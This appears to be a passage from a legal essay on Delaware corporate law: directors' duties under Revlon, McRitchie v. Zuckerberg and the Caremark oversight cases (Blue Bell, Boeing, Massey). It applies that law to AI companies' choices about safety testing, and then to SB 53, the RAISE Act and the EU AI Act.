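Leo Strine, who followed Chandler as head of the Court of Chancery, thought it dangerous to pretend that directors are free to put the public first. In *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit*, Strine (2012) complained that people are shocked whenever a company takes reckless risks for money, yet still expect the next one to restrain itself. His examples were BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the banks whose mortgage trading led to the financial crisis. BP stood to keep all the profit from aggressive drilling, while others would bear most of the environmental damage. Lenders could sell the risky mortgages they wrote and leave the losses to somebody else.

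Strine also argued that people value immediate gains over distant risks, especially when others will share the harm. This tendency could lead a board to skip thorough testing of its models to meet a quarterly target, even if the testing would save the company money over ten years. The directors would then be failing shareholders as well as the public, so their duty to shareholders could not be the reason for skipping the tests.

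Strine called it a myth that some for-profit companies will behave differently in the long run because they have "visionaries who will place some idea of the public good ahead of profit". He argued that founders may profit while doing good for a time, but only shareholders elect the board, and managers eventually have to answer to them. He returned to the subject in 2015, when he was chief justice of Delaware. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Dangers of Denial*, he based his argument on the power that the state's corporation law gives only to stockholders.

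Strine worried that people who trust companies to police themselves will not demand the laws that would protect them. His examples show companies failing to restrain themselves, but he offers little evidence that a mistaken view of directors' duties weakens regulation. He himself mentions another cause, lobbying by the oil industry, which spent about $146 million on it in 2010. His argument also gives an AI company no excuse for resisting safety laws, because he expects companies to seek profit by legal means and wants governments to decide which means are legal.

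### When the company is for sale

The rule that directors selling control of a company must seek the best price for shareholders comes from a 1985 battle for the cosmetics maker Revlon. A smaller company, Pantry Pride, offered $45 a share, and Revlon's board responded with a poison pill and an offer to buy back some of its own shares. In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (Moore, 1986), the Delaware Supreme Court approved both defences because the directors reasonably thought the price far too low.

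Pantry Pride then raised its bid to $50 and later $53, and the board authorised managers to negotiate with other buyers. Moore held that from that point the company was for sale and the directors had become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". But they favoured the investment firm Forstmann Little, which offered $57.25 against Pantry Pride's $56.25, and agreed to terms that ended the bidding. They did this mainly to protect Revlon's noteholders, lenders who were threatening to sue. The court blocked the agreement because directors may not weigh other groups' interests while they are auctioning the company to the highest bidder.

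Directors must take reasonable steps to get the best price available when the company is up for sale, when its break-up becomes inevitable, or when a deal will change who controls it, according to Pillsbury's *Revlon in Review* (2016), a law firm's note. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022), a guide the firm updated in June 2026, stresses that this requirement applies directors' usual duties and does not create a new one.

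Suppose an ordinary AI company receives a cash offer of $130 a share from a buyer who plans to scrap most of its safety testing. The offer alone does not require the board to auction the company. If the directors take advice and honestly conclude that the shares are worth $140 under the present plan, they can refuse to sell. Their estimate may include business they expect the company to win by being careful.

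The buyer might then go directly to the shareholders. To stop the buyer, the board would probably need a poison pill, which it would have to defend under enhanced scrutiny. Evidence that customers pay more for a well-tested model would help its case, and craigslist's owners lost partly because they offered no comparable evidence. If the directors thought the company was worth only $115 on its own and used the pill purely to protect the public, a court following Chandler would probably cancel it.

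If the board has decided to sell for cash, shareholders will leave with their money and gain nothing from the trust that careful testing might earn later. Strine explains the Revlon rule on the ground that once a sale is inevitable, shareholders have no long term left in which helping others could pay off. The board therefore cannot accept $120 a share from a more careful buyer when another bidder offers $130, even if it fears what the higher bidder will do.

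The board may still prefer the lower bid if the higher one is less likely to go through. Suppose the $120 offer is certain, and the shares would be worth $95 if the $130 deal collapsed. With an 80% chance of completion, the $130 offer is worth $123 on average, and the board should take it. With a 60% chance, it is worth only $116. The two offers are worth the same when the chance is about 71%. A regulator's doubts about the careless buyer could therefore decide the matter, but only by reducing what shareholders can expect to receive. If the buyer paid in its own shares instead of cash, its carelessness would also matter because an accident could make those shares worth less.

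A board that wants to keep its technology away from careless buyers therefore has the most freedom before it decides to sell. Shareholders with a majority of the votes have even more. When Knowlton was looking for a buyer, Newmark and Buckmaster told the interested companies that they would not sell their own shares, and Chandler's decision did not require them to.

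## McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024): must Meta's directors count harm to the wider economy?

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. If one of those companies makes money by harming the rest of the economy, these investors may lose more on their other shares than they gain on that one. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, argued that Meta's directors therefore had a duty not to increase the company's profits through such harm. In April 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his suit. It held that directors serve shareholders only in their role as owners of that company and need not protect their other investments.

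### The allegations

McRitchie runs a website about corporate governance and shareholder activism, according to Chase's Associated Press report, *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*. His complaint challenged Meta's whole business model rather than any single decision. The model depends on keeping people on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other platforms so that they see more advertisements. In 2021 it brought in $118 billion of revenue and $39.3 billion of profit.

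McRitchie alleged that Meta put the time people spent on its platforms ahead of their safety. He relied largely on newspaper articles about leaked internal documents. According to the complaint, Meta's own research found that heavier use of Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and the company did nothing because it needed young users. He also alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, refused to change an algorithm that spread angry and false posts, and that the company spent too little on keeping human traffickers off its platforms.

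In 2022 the board opposed four shareholder proposals about harms of this kind, pointing out that Meta had spent $5 billion on safety. McRitchie replied that Meta had returned $44 billion to shareholders in 2021 by buying back its own shares. The comparison suggests that Meta could have afforded to spend more on safety, but it doesn't show whether doing so would have made its shareholders richer or poorer.

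Like the judges in the Cubs case, J. Travis Laster was ruling on an early request to dismiss the suit, so he had to take the allegations as true. His decision therefore doesn't establish what Meta did.

### From Meta's shareholders to the whole economy

McRitchie based his legal argument on the word "stockholders". He argued that directors owe duties to stockholders, that sensible stockholders spread their money across the market, and that their returns therefore depend mainly on how the whole market does, which over time follows the economy. He concluded that to serve stockholders, directors must run the company in the way that is best for the economy. Meta's ownership was consistent with this argument, since institutions such as investment funds held 75% of its publicly traded shares in June 2023.

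McRitchie also claimed that the directors had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion, and Meta required even its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. People with so much of their wealth in one company gain when it outperforms the market, even if it does so by harming other companies. If Laster had accepted this argument, the directors would have had to prove that Meta's business model was entirely fair to shareholders with diversified portfolios. As a fallback, McRitchie suggested trying the rule out on companies large enough to affect the whole economy. Leading AI developers would be obvious candidates.

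Meta's directors agreed that they ran the company for the sake of its own value. Their defence was that Delaware law required it.

### Why the court dismissed the claim

The two sides agreed on the goal the directors had pursued, so Laster had to decide only which goal their duties required. The business judgment rule could not settle that question. Meta's exculpation clause could not settle it either, because directors who deliberately pursued the wrong goal might have acted in bad faith. If McRitchie had been right about the duty, his case would have gone ahead.

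Laster began with the standard formula that directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". He read "its stockholders" to mean the stockholders of that particular company, in their role as investors in it. No Delaware court had spelled this out, and he thought this was because everyone took it for granted.

He then went through earlier decisions that make sense only on this reading. When the Delaware Supreme Court stopped Revlon's directors from favouring noteholders, for example, it did not consider whether shareholders who also held notes would gain overall. Many probably held both, because Revlon had issued the notes in exchange for shares and had taken only 10 million of the 33 million shares offered, a portion from each shareholder. In Riblet Products v. Nagy (1996), the majority owners of a company fired its chief executive, who owned 15% of the shares. He could sue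 for breach of his employment contract, but the same court held that firing him did not breach any duty they owed him as a shareholder.

Takeover cases provide more evidence that directors' duties don't extend to their shareholders' stakes in other companies. Suppose one company buys another for $2 billion more than it is worth, and an investor owns 1% of each. The investor's $20 million gain as a seller cancels out the $20 million loss as a buyer. If directors worked for investors like this one, the price would hardly matter, and judges would ask whether the merged business would be more productive. Delaware judges have instead spent decades asking whether the sellers were paid enough.

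Laster traced the duty back to the early nineteenth century, when American courts first treated directors as fiduciaries. In an 1832 New York case, directors who had raised money to mine coal used it to speculate in stocks for themselves. They were answerable for that money because shareholders had entrusted it to them. Laster wrote that shareholders do not entrust a corporation with "their hopes and dreams" or the rest of their savings. He called the resulting obligation "inherently financial and firm specific".

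As a trial judge, he could not overturn the Delaware Supreme Court decisions that rest on this view. He added that he would not have been persuaded to change the law anyway.

### The polluting factory

Laster thought McRitchie's best argument was about externalities. He described a factory that can use either a cheap process that pollutes heavily or a more expensive one that pollutes less. The owners keep all the savings from the cheap process, while the surrounding community suffers most of the harm from the pollution. McRitchie wanted directors' duties to stop owners from gaining in this way. Laster replied that governments can stop them directly by banning the process, taxing the pollution or subsidising a cleaner alternative.

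He considered company law a poor substitute. Delaware is one of fifty states competing to attract corporations, and if it tried to regulate externalities for the whole country, companies that objected could incorporate elsewhere. Asking it to do more than make directors obey other laws would be "to pick the wrong tool for the job". This argument is weaker when no other law covers the danger, as Anthropic's founders thought was true of advanced AI, but companies could still leave Delaware to avoid a strict new duty.

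Laster was uneasy about asking judges to weigh effects on the economy, though he did not rule that they are incapable of it. Under McRitchie's rule, directors with large holdings in their own company would have to prove in court that their decisions had not harmed the economy as a whole. Morris James, the Delaware law firm, read Laster as doubting that a court was the right place for such broad economic questions. McRitchie claimed only that economic output was lower than it would have been if Meta had behaved better, not that it had fallen. To test that claim, a judge would have to estimate how the economy would have performed if Instagram had been different.

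### What follows for a cautious board

The directors of an ordinary corporation do not have to count harm to outsiders for its own sake. They may count it when it affects the company, and Laster wrote that they should. McRitchie had argued that existing law barred directors from considering wider costs at all, which Laster called a caricature. Laster wrote that a company that keeps doing serious harm to the economy may become a "pariah", and he did not think such a company could create lasting value for its shareholders.

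In the earlier example of a three-month delay to an AI model, the board may therefore count the $2 billion that the delay saves outsiders only to the extent that it benefits the company, for example through customers' trust or lighter regulation. If the directors release the model immediately, a shareholder who holds shares across the whole market cannot sue them for ignoring the rest of the $2 billion.

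The duty Laster described can lead directors to harm outsiders, although harm is never its goal and he stressed that directors cannot loyally break the law for profit. If the factory's directors honestly believe that the dirtier process is legal and will make the company more valuable over the long term, they should choose it. Likewise, an AI company's directors should release the model if they believe that the delay would leave shareholders $200 million worse off. Laster did not have to decide whether a board may spend too much on protecting the public, because nobody had sued Meta for spending $5 billion on safety.

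Even so, a court might not punish directors for delaying. Laster discussed an article by the law professor Jeffrey Gordon, who argues that big investors should press companies to consider investors' whole portfolios, and that the business judgment rule would protect directors who agreed. John Coffee, another law professor, adds that exculpation clauses would protect independent directors who could give credible reasons. Laster neither adopted nor rejected these views. Both concern what directors can do without being held liable, whereas McRitchie wanted to make directors liable for refusing to consider those portfolios.

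The database entry for Laster's opinion lists no appeal, and Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Decisions of Delaware Courts* (2025), a law firm's survey, cites only the Chancery ruling. The Court of Chancery restated the duty in July 2026, in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park. It held that directors of traditional corporations must "seek to maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term", according to Greco and Guarnera's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) reports that the court also held that directors of public benefit corporations do not have to maximise shareholders' value even when they approve a change of control.

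Union pension funds and other Meta shareholders have since asked the Court of Chancery to block a plan for non-voting shares. They say the plan would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock while keeping control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. The court has set a hearing for January 2027. Laster's ruling is no obstacle to this more conventional complaint, because it concerns the investors' rights in Meta itself.

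### Managing for whole portfolios

The idea that investors care about more than one company predates McRitchie. In 1991 Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two leading scholars of law and economics, wrote that a diversified investor does not want one firm to gain if the gain "comes out of the hide of some other corporation". But they were mainly arguing for fewer lawsuits over takeovers, and did not propose that directors owe duties to diversified investors. The law professor Henry Hu endorsed a version of such a duty in 1990 but withdrew his support a year later.

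The delay example shows the theory's appeal. The delay costs the company's shareholders $200 million on average. If a quarter of the $100 billion of outside damage would fall on other listed companies, cutting the risk by two percentage points would save those companies $500 million on average. Investors who owned the same fraction of every company would therefore gain $300 million together. They would break even if only a tenth of the damage fell on other listed companies. If customers bought from a rival during the delay, these investors would do better still, because they own shares in the rival too.

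The theory counts only harm that reaches share prices, though. If the damage were mostly injuries to people who own few shares, a diversified investor's portfolio would hardly suffer. The investor might also profit from things that are bad for the public. Laster drew this objection from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that firms also harm one another by competing. A company that raises its output takes business from its competitors and pushes prices down. Investors who own all the competitors might prefer them to produce less and charge more. If a board delayed an AI model for the sake of its shareholders' portfolios, an outsider could struggle to tell whether it was protecting the public from an accident or protecting a rival's profits.

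Shareholders also own different portfolios, and the law professor Richard Booth raises the practical question of which ones directors should favour. He concludes that directors should concentrate on their own company even if diversified investors own most of it.

### Shareholders' welfare and market value

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales make a different objection to maximising share prices in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argue that shareholders are ordinary people with moral and social concerns, so companies should pursue what their shareholders want, which may not be the highest share price. Milton Friedman had argued that companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes. Hart and Zingales answer that this works only if repairing a harm costs no more than avoiding it. For example, if a shop sells high-capacity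 gun magazines, its shareholders may prevent fewer deaths by donating the profits than the shop could by not selling the magazines.

Their argument applies well to AI safety. If the company releases the model immediately, its shareholders are $200 million better off on average, but they cannot use that money to buy the safety they gave up, because only the company can delay its own model. A board that considers only the share price is worse for shareholders who would give up $200 million to spare others $2 billion of expected damage.

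Hart and Zingales would find out what shareholders want by letting them vote on company policy. At Meta, Zuckerberg would decide the vote. He owned 13.6% of the company but controlled a majority of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. More broadly, Kahan and Rock doubt that people who cannot agree on social problems as voters will agree on them as shareholders. That doubt has less force for a narrow question, such as whether to spend three more months testing a model, than for a company's whole effect on society.

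Delaware has not adopted this theory either. Laster did not have to rule on it because McRitchie argued only about shareholders' financial interests. But an "inherently financial" duty excludes shareholders' moral preferences unless they affect the company's value.

### If the rest of the portfolio is at stake

The case for considering shareholders' whole portfolios is stronger when the danger is a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion disaster, a $400 million delay that cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points saved the company's own shareholders at most $200 million on average. If $3 trillion of the damage to outsiders fell on other listed companies, the delay would save diversified investors another $600 million on average, leaving them up to $400 million better off overall. Limited liability protects them from the company's debts to its victims, but not from losses on their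 other shares.

Booth's question about whose portfolio to favour also matters less here, since a disaster on this scale would hurt nearly every portfolio. Investors who own shares in several AI developers have a particular reason to want all of them to be careful, because they gain little when one developer beats another and lose heavily if the race ends in disaster.

Even so, a portfolio can't lose more than its full value, so a disaster that wiped out every listed company would cost investors as much as one that also killed everyone. Hart and Zingales's theory does better on this point, because shareholders presumably care about their own lives and their children's. Diversified investors also share in the benefits of AI across the economy, so they lose more than the developer does if a useful model arrives late. The delay may also achieve little if a less careful rival releases a similar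 model first.

Laster rejected a special rule for companies that affect the whole economy, and his reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so the legal obstacle is the same even for a catastrophe. Cases about catastrophic risk would also be the hardest for judges to decide. The benefit of the delay depends on a 0.02 percentage point change in the risk, which no past record could confirm, and experts for the two sides might give estimates that differ a hundredfold.

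### Writing a different duty into the certificate

Laster described three ways that a company's certificate of incorporation could give people who agree with McRitchie what they want. The certificate can limit the company's purpose to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, in which case a shareholder could ask a court to declare other activities void. It can allow the company and its directors to use their powers only for the benefit of diversified investors. Or it can redefine the directors' duties directly. Laster reasoned that this last method should work because Delaware's statute already lets public benefit corporations balance shareholders' returns against other interests, which suggests that an ordinary corporation could adopt a similar clause.

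An AI company could presumably use the same methods for safety. Its certificate might allow directors to delay a model to protect the public even if they expect shareholders to lose money.

Laster's sample clauses have not been tested. He wrote only that redefining the duties "would seem" to shift them, and a certificate cannot contradict Delaware's statutes or its settled public policy. A clause that only permits caution protects a board that wants to be careful but does not restrain one that doesn't. A clause that requires caution would give shareholders grounds to sue a reckless board, but the people whom the company endangers still could not sue under it.

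A clause is easiest to add to the certificate of incorporation while the founders own all the shares. After that, Delaware law requires the board to propose the change and, normally, holders of a majority of the voting power to approve it. The same process can remove the clause, unless the certificate makes removal harder. At Meta, no such change could pass without the approval of Zuckerberg, whose conduct McRitchie was complaining about.

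Laster suggested that founders will be able to raise money more cheaply if they are right that investors want these clauses. This is doubtful, because an investor gets most of the benefit of one company's restraint without owning that company's shares. If the polluting factory switches to the cleaner process, the gain goes to its neighbours and the firms that employ them, while the factory's shares lose value. Investors would pay less for those shares even if they all wanted every factory to be cleaner. A law that applied to every factory would avoid this problem.

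## Blue Bell, Boeing and Massey: when neglecting safety breaches directors' duties

Governments have passed safety laws for food, aircraft and mines, and directors may not ignore them, however much money that would save. Shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the aircraft manufacturer Boeing and the coal company Massey sued directors for breaching their duty of loyalty by neglecting safety. In all three cases, Delaware judges thought the claims strong enough to go forward. This is the same duty that supposedly stops boards from spending on safety.

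### The oversight duty

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that paid doctors for referring patients to it, which is illegal when government health programmes cover the treatment. Caremark pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. William Allen, then head of the Court of Chancery, thought the claim was weak, and in 1996 he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he added that directors must try in good faith to make sure that news of lawbreaking reaches them.

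The Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test with two branches in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors breach the oversight duty if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and controlling central legal and safety risks, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, typically by ignoring red flags. The court treated both failures as disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect directors.

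Under either branch, a shareholder must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Neither a disaster nor a reporting system that works badly is enough. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The Delaware Supreme Court still endorsed that description 23 years later, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), a note by the law firm Jones Day.

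Shareholders usually look for evidence before they sue. Delaware lets them inspect company records if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing, and they ask for the minutes of board meetings. If safety never appears in years of minutes, a judge may infer that the board never discussed it. In 2025, Delaware limited these inspections mainly to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations, but those matter most in an oversight case.

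In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the duty of oversight too, within their own areas of responsibility. An AI company's head of safety who learned that a model could help someone make a pathogen would therefore have to report it to more senior officers or the board.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

In early 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States, had an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that can kill people with weak immune systems. Three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workers, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted existing shareholders.

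One of them, Jack Marchand, brought a derivative suit. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so contamination was its most serious risk. Yet the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Inspectors had found poor hygiene at Blue Bell's plants for several years, and the company's own tests had found listeria. The board's minutes contained no sign that managers had told the directors about either.

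The trial judge dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers briefed the board on operations, so in the judge's view the company had a system and Marchand was only complaining that it had failed. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Strine, by then chief justice, wrote that the manuals and inspections showed what managers did to satisfy regulators, but not that the directors themselves had made any effort to monitor food safety, which he called "mission critical" for a company with a single product. He held that Marchand's allegations, if true, would amount to bad faith, but did not decide whether the directors were liable.

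The directors settled in 2020 for $60 million. In the same year Blue Bell paid $17.25 million in criminal penalties for shipping contaminated food.

The court asked very little of the board. A standing agenda item on food safety and an instruction to report every positive listeria test would probably have defeated the claim, at least if the directors had read the reports. A board that fails this standard is hardly sacrificing safety for the shareholders' benefit. Blue Bell's directors saved their shareholders almost nothing by leaving food safety off the agenda, and the outbreak nearly destroyed the company.

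### Boeing after the first crash

Boeing's directors had more warning. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the shareholders who sued put Boeing's costs at more than $20 billion.

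In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claims against Boeing's directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. On the facts alleged, Boeing failed both branches of the test. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors didn't discuss it regularly or have a procedure for hearing about it from staff. Managers decided when to tell the board about safety, and usually did so in reports on production or cost. Boeing answered that the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft. Zurn thought, as Strine had about Blue Bell's inspections, that a regulator's approval didn't relieve the board of its own duty to oversee safety.

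The first crash was the red flag. According to the complaint, the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem, learned about the software from the press, and put off investigating it themselves. They set up a committee on aircraft safety only after the second crash.

Zurn also had to find signs that the directors knew they were falling short. One was a senior director's claim to journalists that the board had responded quickly and thoroughly to the crashes. The board's papers, as the shareholders described them, contradicted him, but his claim suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing. AI companies that publish detailed promises about how their boards supervise safety run the same risk, because a shareholder can compare those promises with the minutes.

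The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and the company agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

A safety committee would have been worth the money for Boeing. If it had cost $10 million a year and the crashes cost $20 billion, it would have paid for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.05 percentage points. A duty to maximise the company's value gives directors no reason to go without such a committee. The oversight duty mostly punishes neglect like this, which harms both shareholders and the public.

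### Massey and profitable lawbreaking

The harder case is a company that makes money by breaking safety rules. Massey Energy was the sixth largest coal mining company in the United States when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. Shareholders were already suing Massey's directors when a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, agreed to buy the company. The shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the sale. The facts below come from the decision by Strine (2011), then a trial judge, in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. They are what he expected the evidence to show at trial.

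Don Blankenship, the chief executive, believed that he understood mine safety better than the government's inspectors. In a 2005 memo, he told the heads of Massey's underground mines to ignore any request to "do anything other than run coal", including requests to build overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation. Days later he sent a second memo denying that he had put profit ahead of safety. Strine thought employees could reasonably conclude that anyone who wanted to advance at Massey should not question putting profit first. A jury awarded $2 million to a Massey safety inspector who said the company had fired him for reporting violations.

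Massey had been punished before. In 2008 it pleaded guilty to criminal safety violations over a fire that had killed two miners, and paid $4.5 million. It also paid $20 million to settle 4,500 alleged breaches of its water permits, a record at the time for that kind of offence. The settlement came to about $4,400 a breach, and its total was well under 1% of what the company's shares were worth in 2010. Massey also had a reporting system on paper. To settle an earlier shareholder suit, the board had set up a safety and environmental committee with quarterly reports, which had existed for less than two years when the mine exploded.

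Strine refused to stop the sale, but he found that "there seems little doubt" that the suit against the directors would survive a motion to dismiss, according to *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, a later Delaware Court of Chancery decision in the same dispute. He reasoned that Delaware does not charter lawbreakers. The state's code allows corporations to pursue only lawful business, so directors cannot be loyal to a corporation while knowingly making it seek profit illegally.

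Suppose safety law requires a mine to have ventilation that costs $5 million a year. If the company leaves it out, it has a 40% chance of being caught and fined $500,000, which makes the expected fine $200,000. Even with a few hundred thousand dollars in expected damages, the company gains more than $4 million by breaking the law. If directors had to maximise the company's value by any means, they would have to break it. But Delaware law forbids them to do so if they know the ventilation is required, and the business judgment rule will not protect their decision even if they weighed the costs carefully.

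This limit has to be separate from the duty to maximise value, because shareholders don't always lose when a company neglects safety. On the day Massey's board agreed to the sale, Alpha's offer was worth 27% more than Massey's shares on the day of the explosion. Some of that gain came from a general rise in coal shares, but Strine calculated that the offer still beat the industry's share index by 6.9%. The takeover premium made up for the damage, and shareholders who held on throughout came out ahead. They might have done better without the disaster, but a director who watched only the share price could easily have decided that Massey's methods were worth the risk.

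The ban covers knowing violations. Directors may still lobby against a rule they think foolish, challenge it in court, or follow a reasonable reading of it that later proves wrong. Blankenship was entitled to criticise the inspectors in public, as he often did, but not to run the mines as if the rules they enforced did not apply.

Massey's directors never had to answer the claims at trial. Alpha acquired the right to sue them when it bought the company, and in 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' suit because the shareholders had lost standing when the sale closed, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017), a law firm's summary. Strine had already doubted that the claims were worth much to the company. Shareholders would have had to prove what each director knew, insurers might have refused to pay for deliberate wrongdoing,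 and even wealthy directors could not have covered a loss of that size. Blankenship left with about $12 million in severance. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he went to prison for a year.

### Where the duty stops

Blue Bell and Boeing are exceptions. Judges dismiss most oversight claims early, because nearly every large company has some kind of reporting system and shareholders can rarely show that directors knew it was failing.

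The duty also covers only some risks. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors for ignoring warnings about the mortgage market, in which the bank lost tens of billions of dollars. In 2009 Chandler, who decided the craigslist case a year later, dismissed the oversight claims. The directors had misjudged the risk of the bank's investments rather than overlooked fraud or lawbreaking, and the business judgment rule protects that kind of mistake.

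An AI model that fails commercially is a business risk of the Citigroup kind. A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon looks more like Boeing's aircraft, because the company's main product would cause deaths. But Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation, and until recently AI developers did not. The 2022 SolarWinds decision suggests why this could matter. Hackers had put malicious code into the company's software updates, which went to thousands of customers, including government agencies. The board had gone well over a year without a report on cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the shareholders' suit, partly because they could not point to any law that the company had broken. The judge thought the board's supervision was poor but not in bad faith.

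The duty also does not protect the public directly. Boeing's insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. If a harm to outsiders costs the company nothing, its shareholders have no damages to recover.

Directors must find out about danger and respond to it in good faith, but they don't have to choose the safest response. Suppose the board considering the three-month delay reads the test results, discusses them and releases the model immediately because it thinks that is better for the company. It has probably met its oversight duty, provided the release is lawful.

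After Blue Bell and Boeing, a board takes a legal risk if it doesn't ask how dangerous its model is. As argued earlier, it might still be tempted not to ask, because a written estimate of shareholders' losses makes directors easier to sue. A well-advised board will collect the evidence about danger and, if it wants to delay, explain how the delay serves the company.

### Three laws for AI developers

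AI developers now face safety laws too. The main requirements of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most capable systems. The European Union's AI Act regulates all general-purpose models sold in Europe and sets stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model is trained using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

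| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements for the largest developers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
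| AI Act (EU) | Rules in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws are more vulnerable to change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

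SB 53 requires a company to write a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law does not set an amount of testing, but the company must comply with what it has written. If an AI company commits in its framework to three months of tests before it releases a model like the one in the example, the law then requires those tests, even if they leave shareholders worse off.

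The largest fine for the violation would be $1 million, while the delay would cost $400 million. On those two figures alone, the company would be $399 million better off breaking its promise. Under the Massey principle, even such a small fine matters, because directors who knowingly approve the early release are disloyal even if every shareholder profits.

The company can legally avoid the tests by changing its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a significant change and its reasons within 30 days, but not to get anyone's permission. If the company drops the promise before releasing the model, the three months of tests become voluntary again, and the board again weighs them against shareholders' interests. The publicity may discourage the company from doing this, especially if customers or employees care about the promise.

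New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No company could have escaped this ban by rewriting its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's rules are harder to avoid. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if its own policies don't require it to, and the European Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of $1.2 billion, three times what the delay would cost. But the Act describes the required measures in general terms, so a company and its regulator could reasonably disagree about whether three more months of tests are necessary. A developer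 can also keep a model out of Europe and release it elsewhere.

In all three places, the law now clearly requires some precautions, such as reporting serious incidents. Directors cannot withhold such a report to protect the share price.

Breaking a safety law can also cost a company far more than the fine. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that if a company violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that follows, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. They add that judges count it against a company if it ignored its industry's usual safety practices. Both make it easier for victims to win damages, which raises what the company should expect to lose if a disaster happens. In the example, the delay starts to pay for itself once that loss reaches $20 billion. A safety statute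 can push the loss above that amount even if the statute's own fines are trivial.

The effect has limits. Victims must still prove that the company's model caused their injury, which may be difficult if a criminal used the model and hid the evidence. The company also cannot pay out more than it has. Van der Merwe and his co-authors therefore prefer regulation to lawsuits for the largest dangers.

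### What an AI company's board would have to do

Delaware's courts had not yet tested the oversight duty on AI as of May 2026, when Petrin (2026) reviewed the law in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*. He thinks the "mission critical" reasoning of the Blue Bell case could make claims easier where AI is central to a company's business or poses high risks. Both descriptions fit the leading developers. Private ownership would not protect them, since Blue Bell was also privately held.

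The closest case so far concerned privacy. Meta, which develops AI models as well as running Facebook, paid a $5 billion Federal Trade Commission fine in 2019 over its handling of users' data. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers for letting the company violate an earlier FTC order, alleging both failed oversight and deliberate lawbreaking. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day for $190 million.

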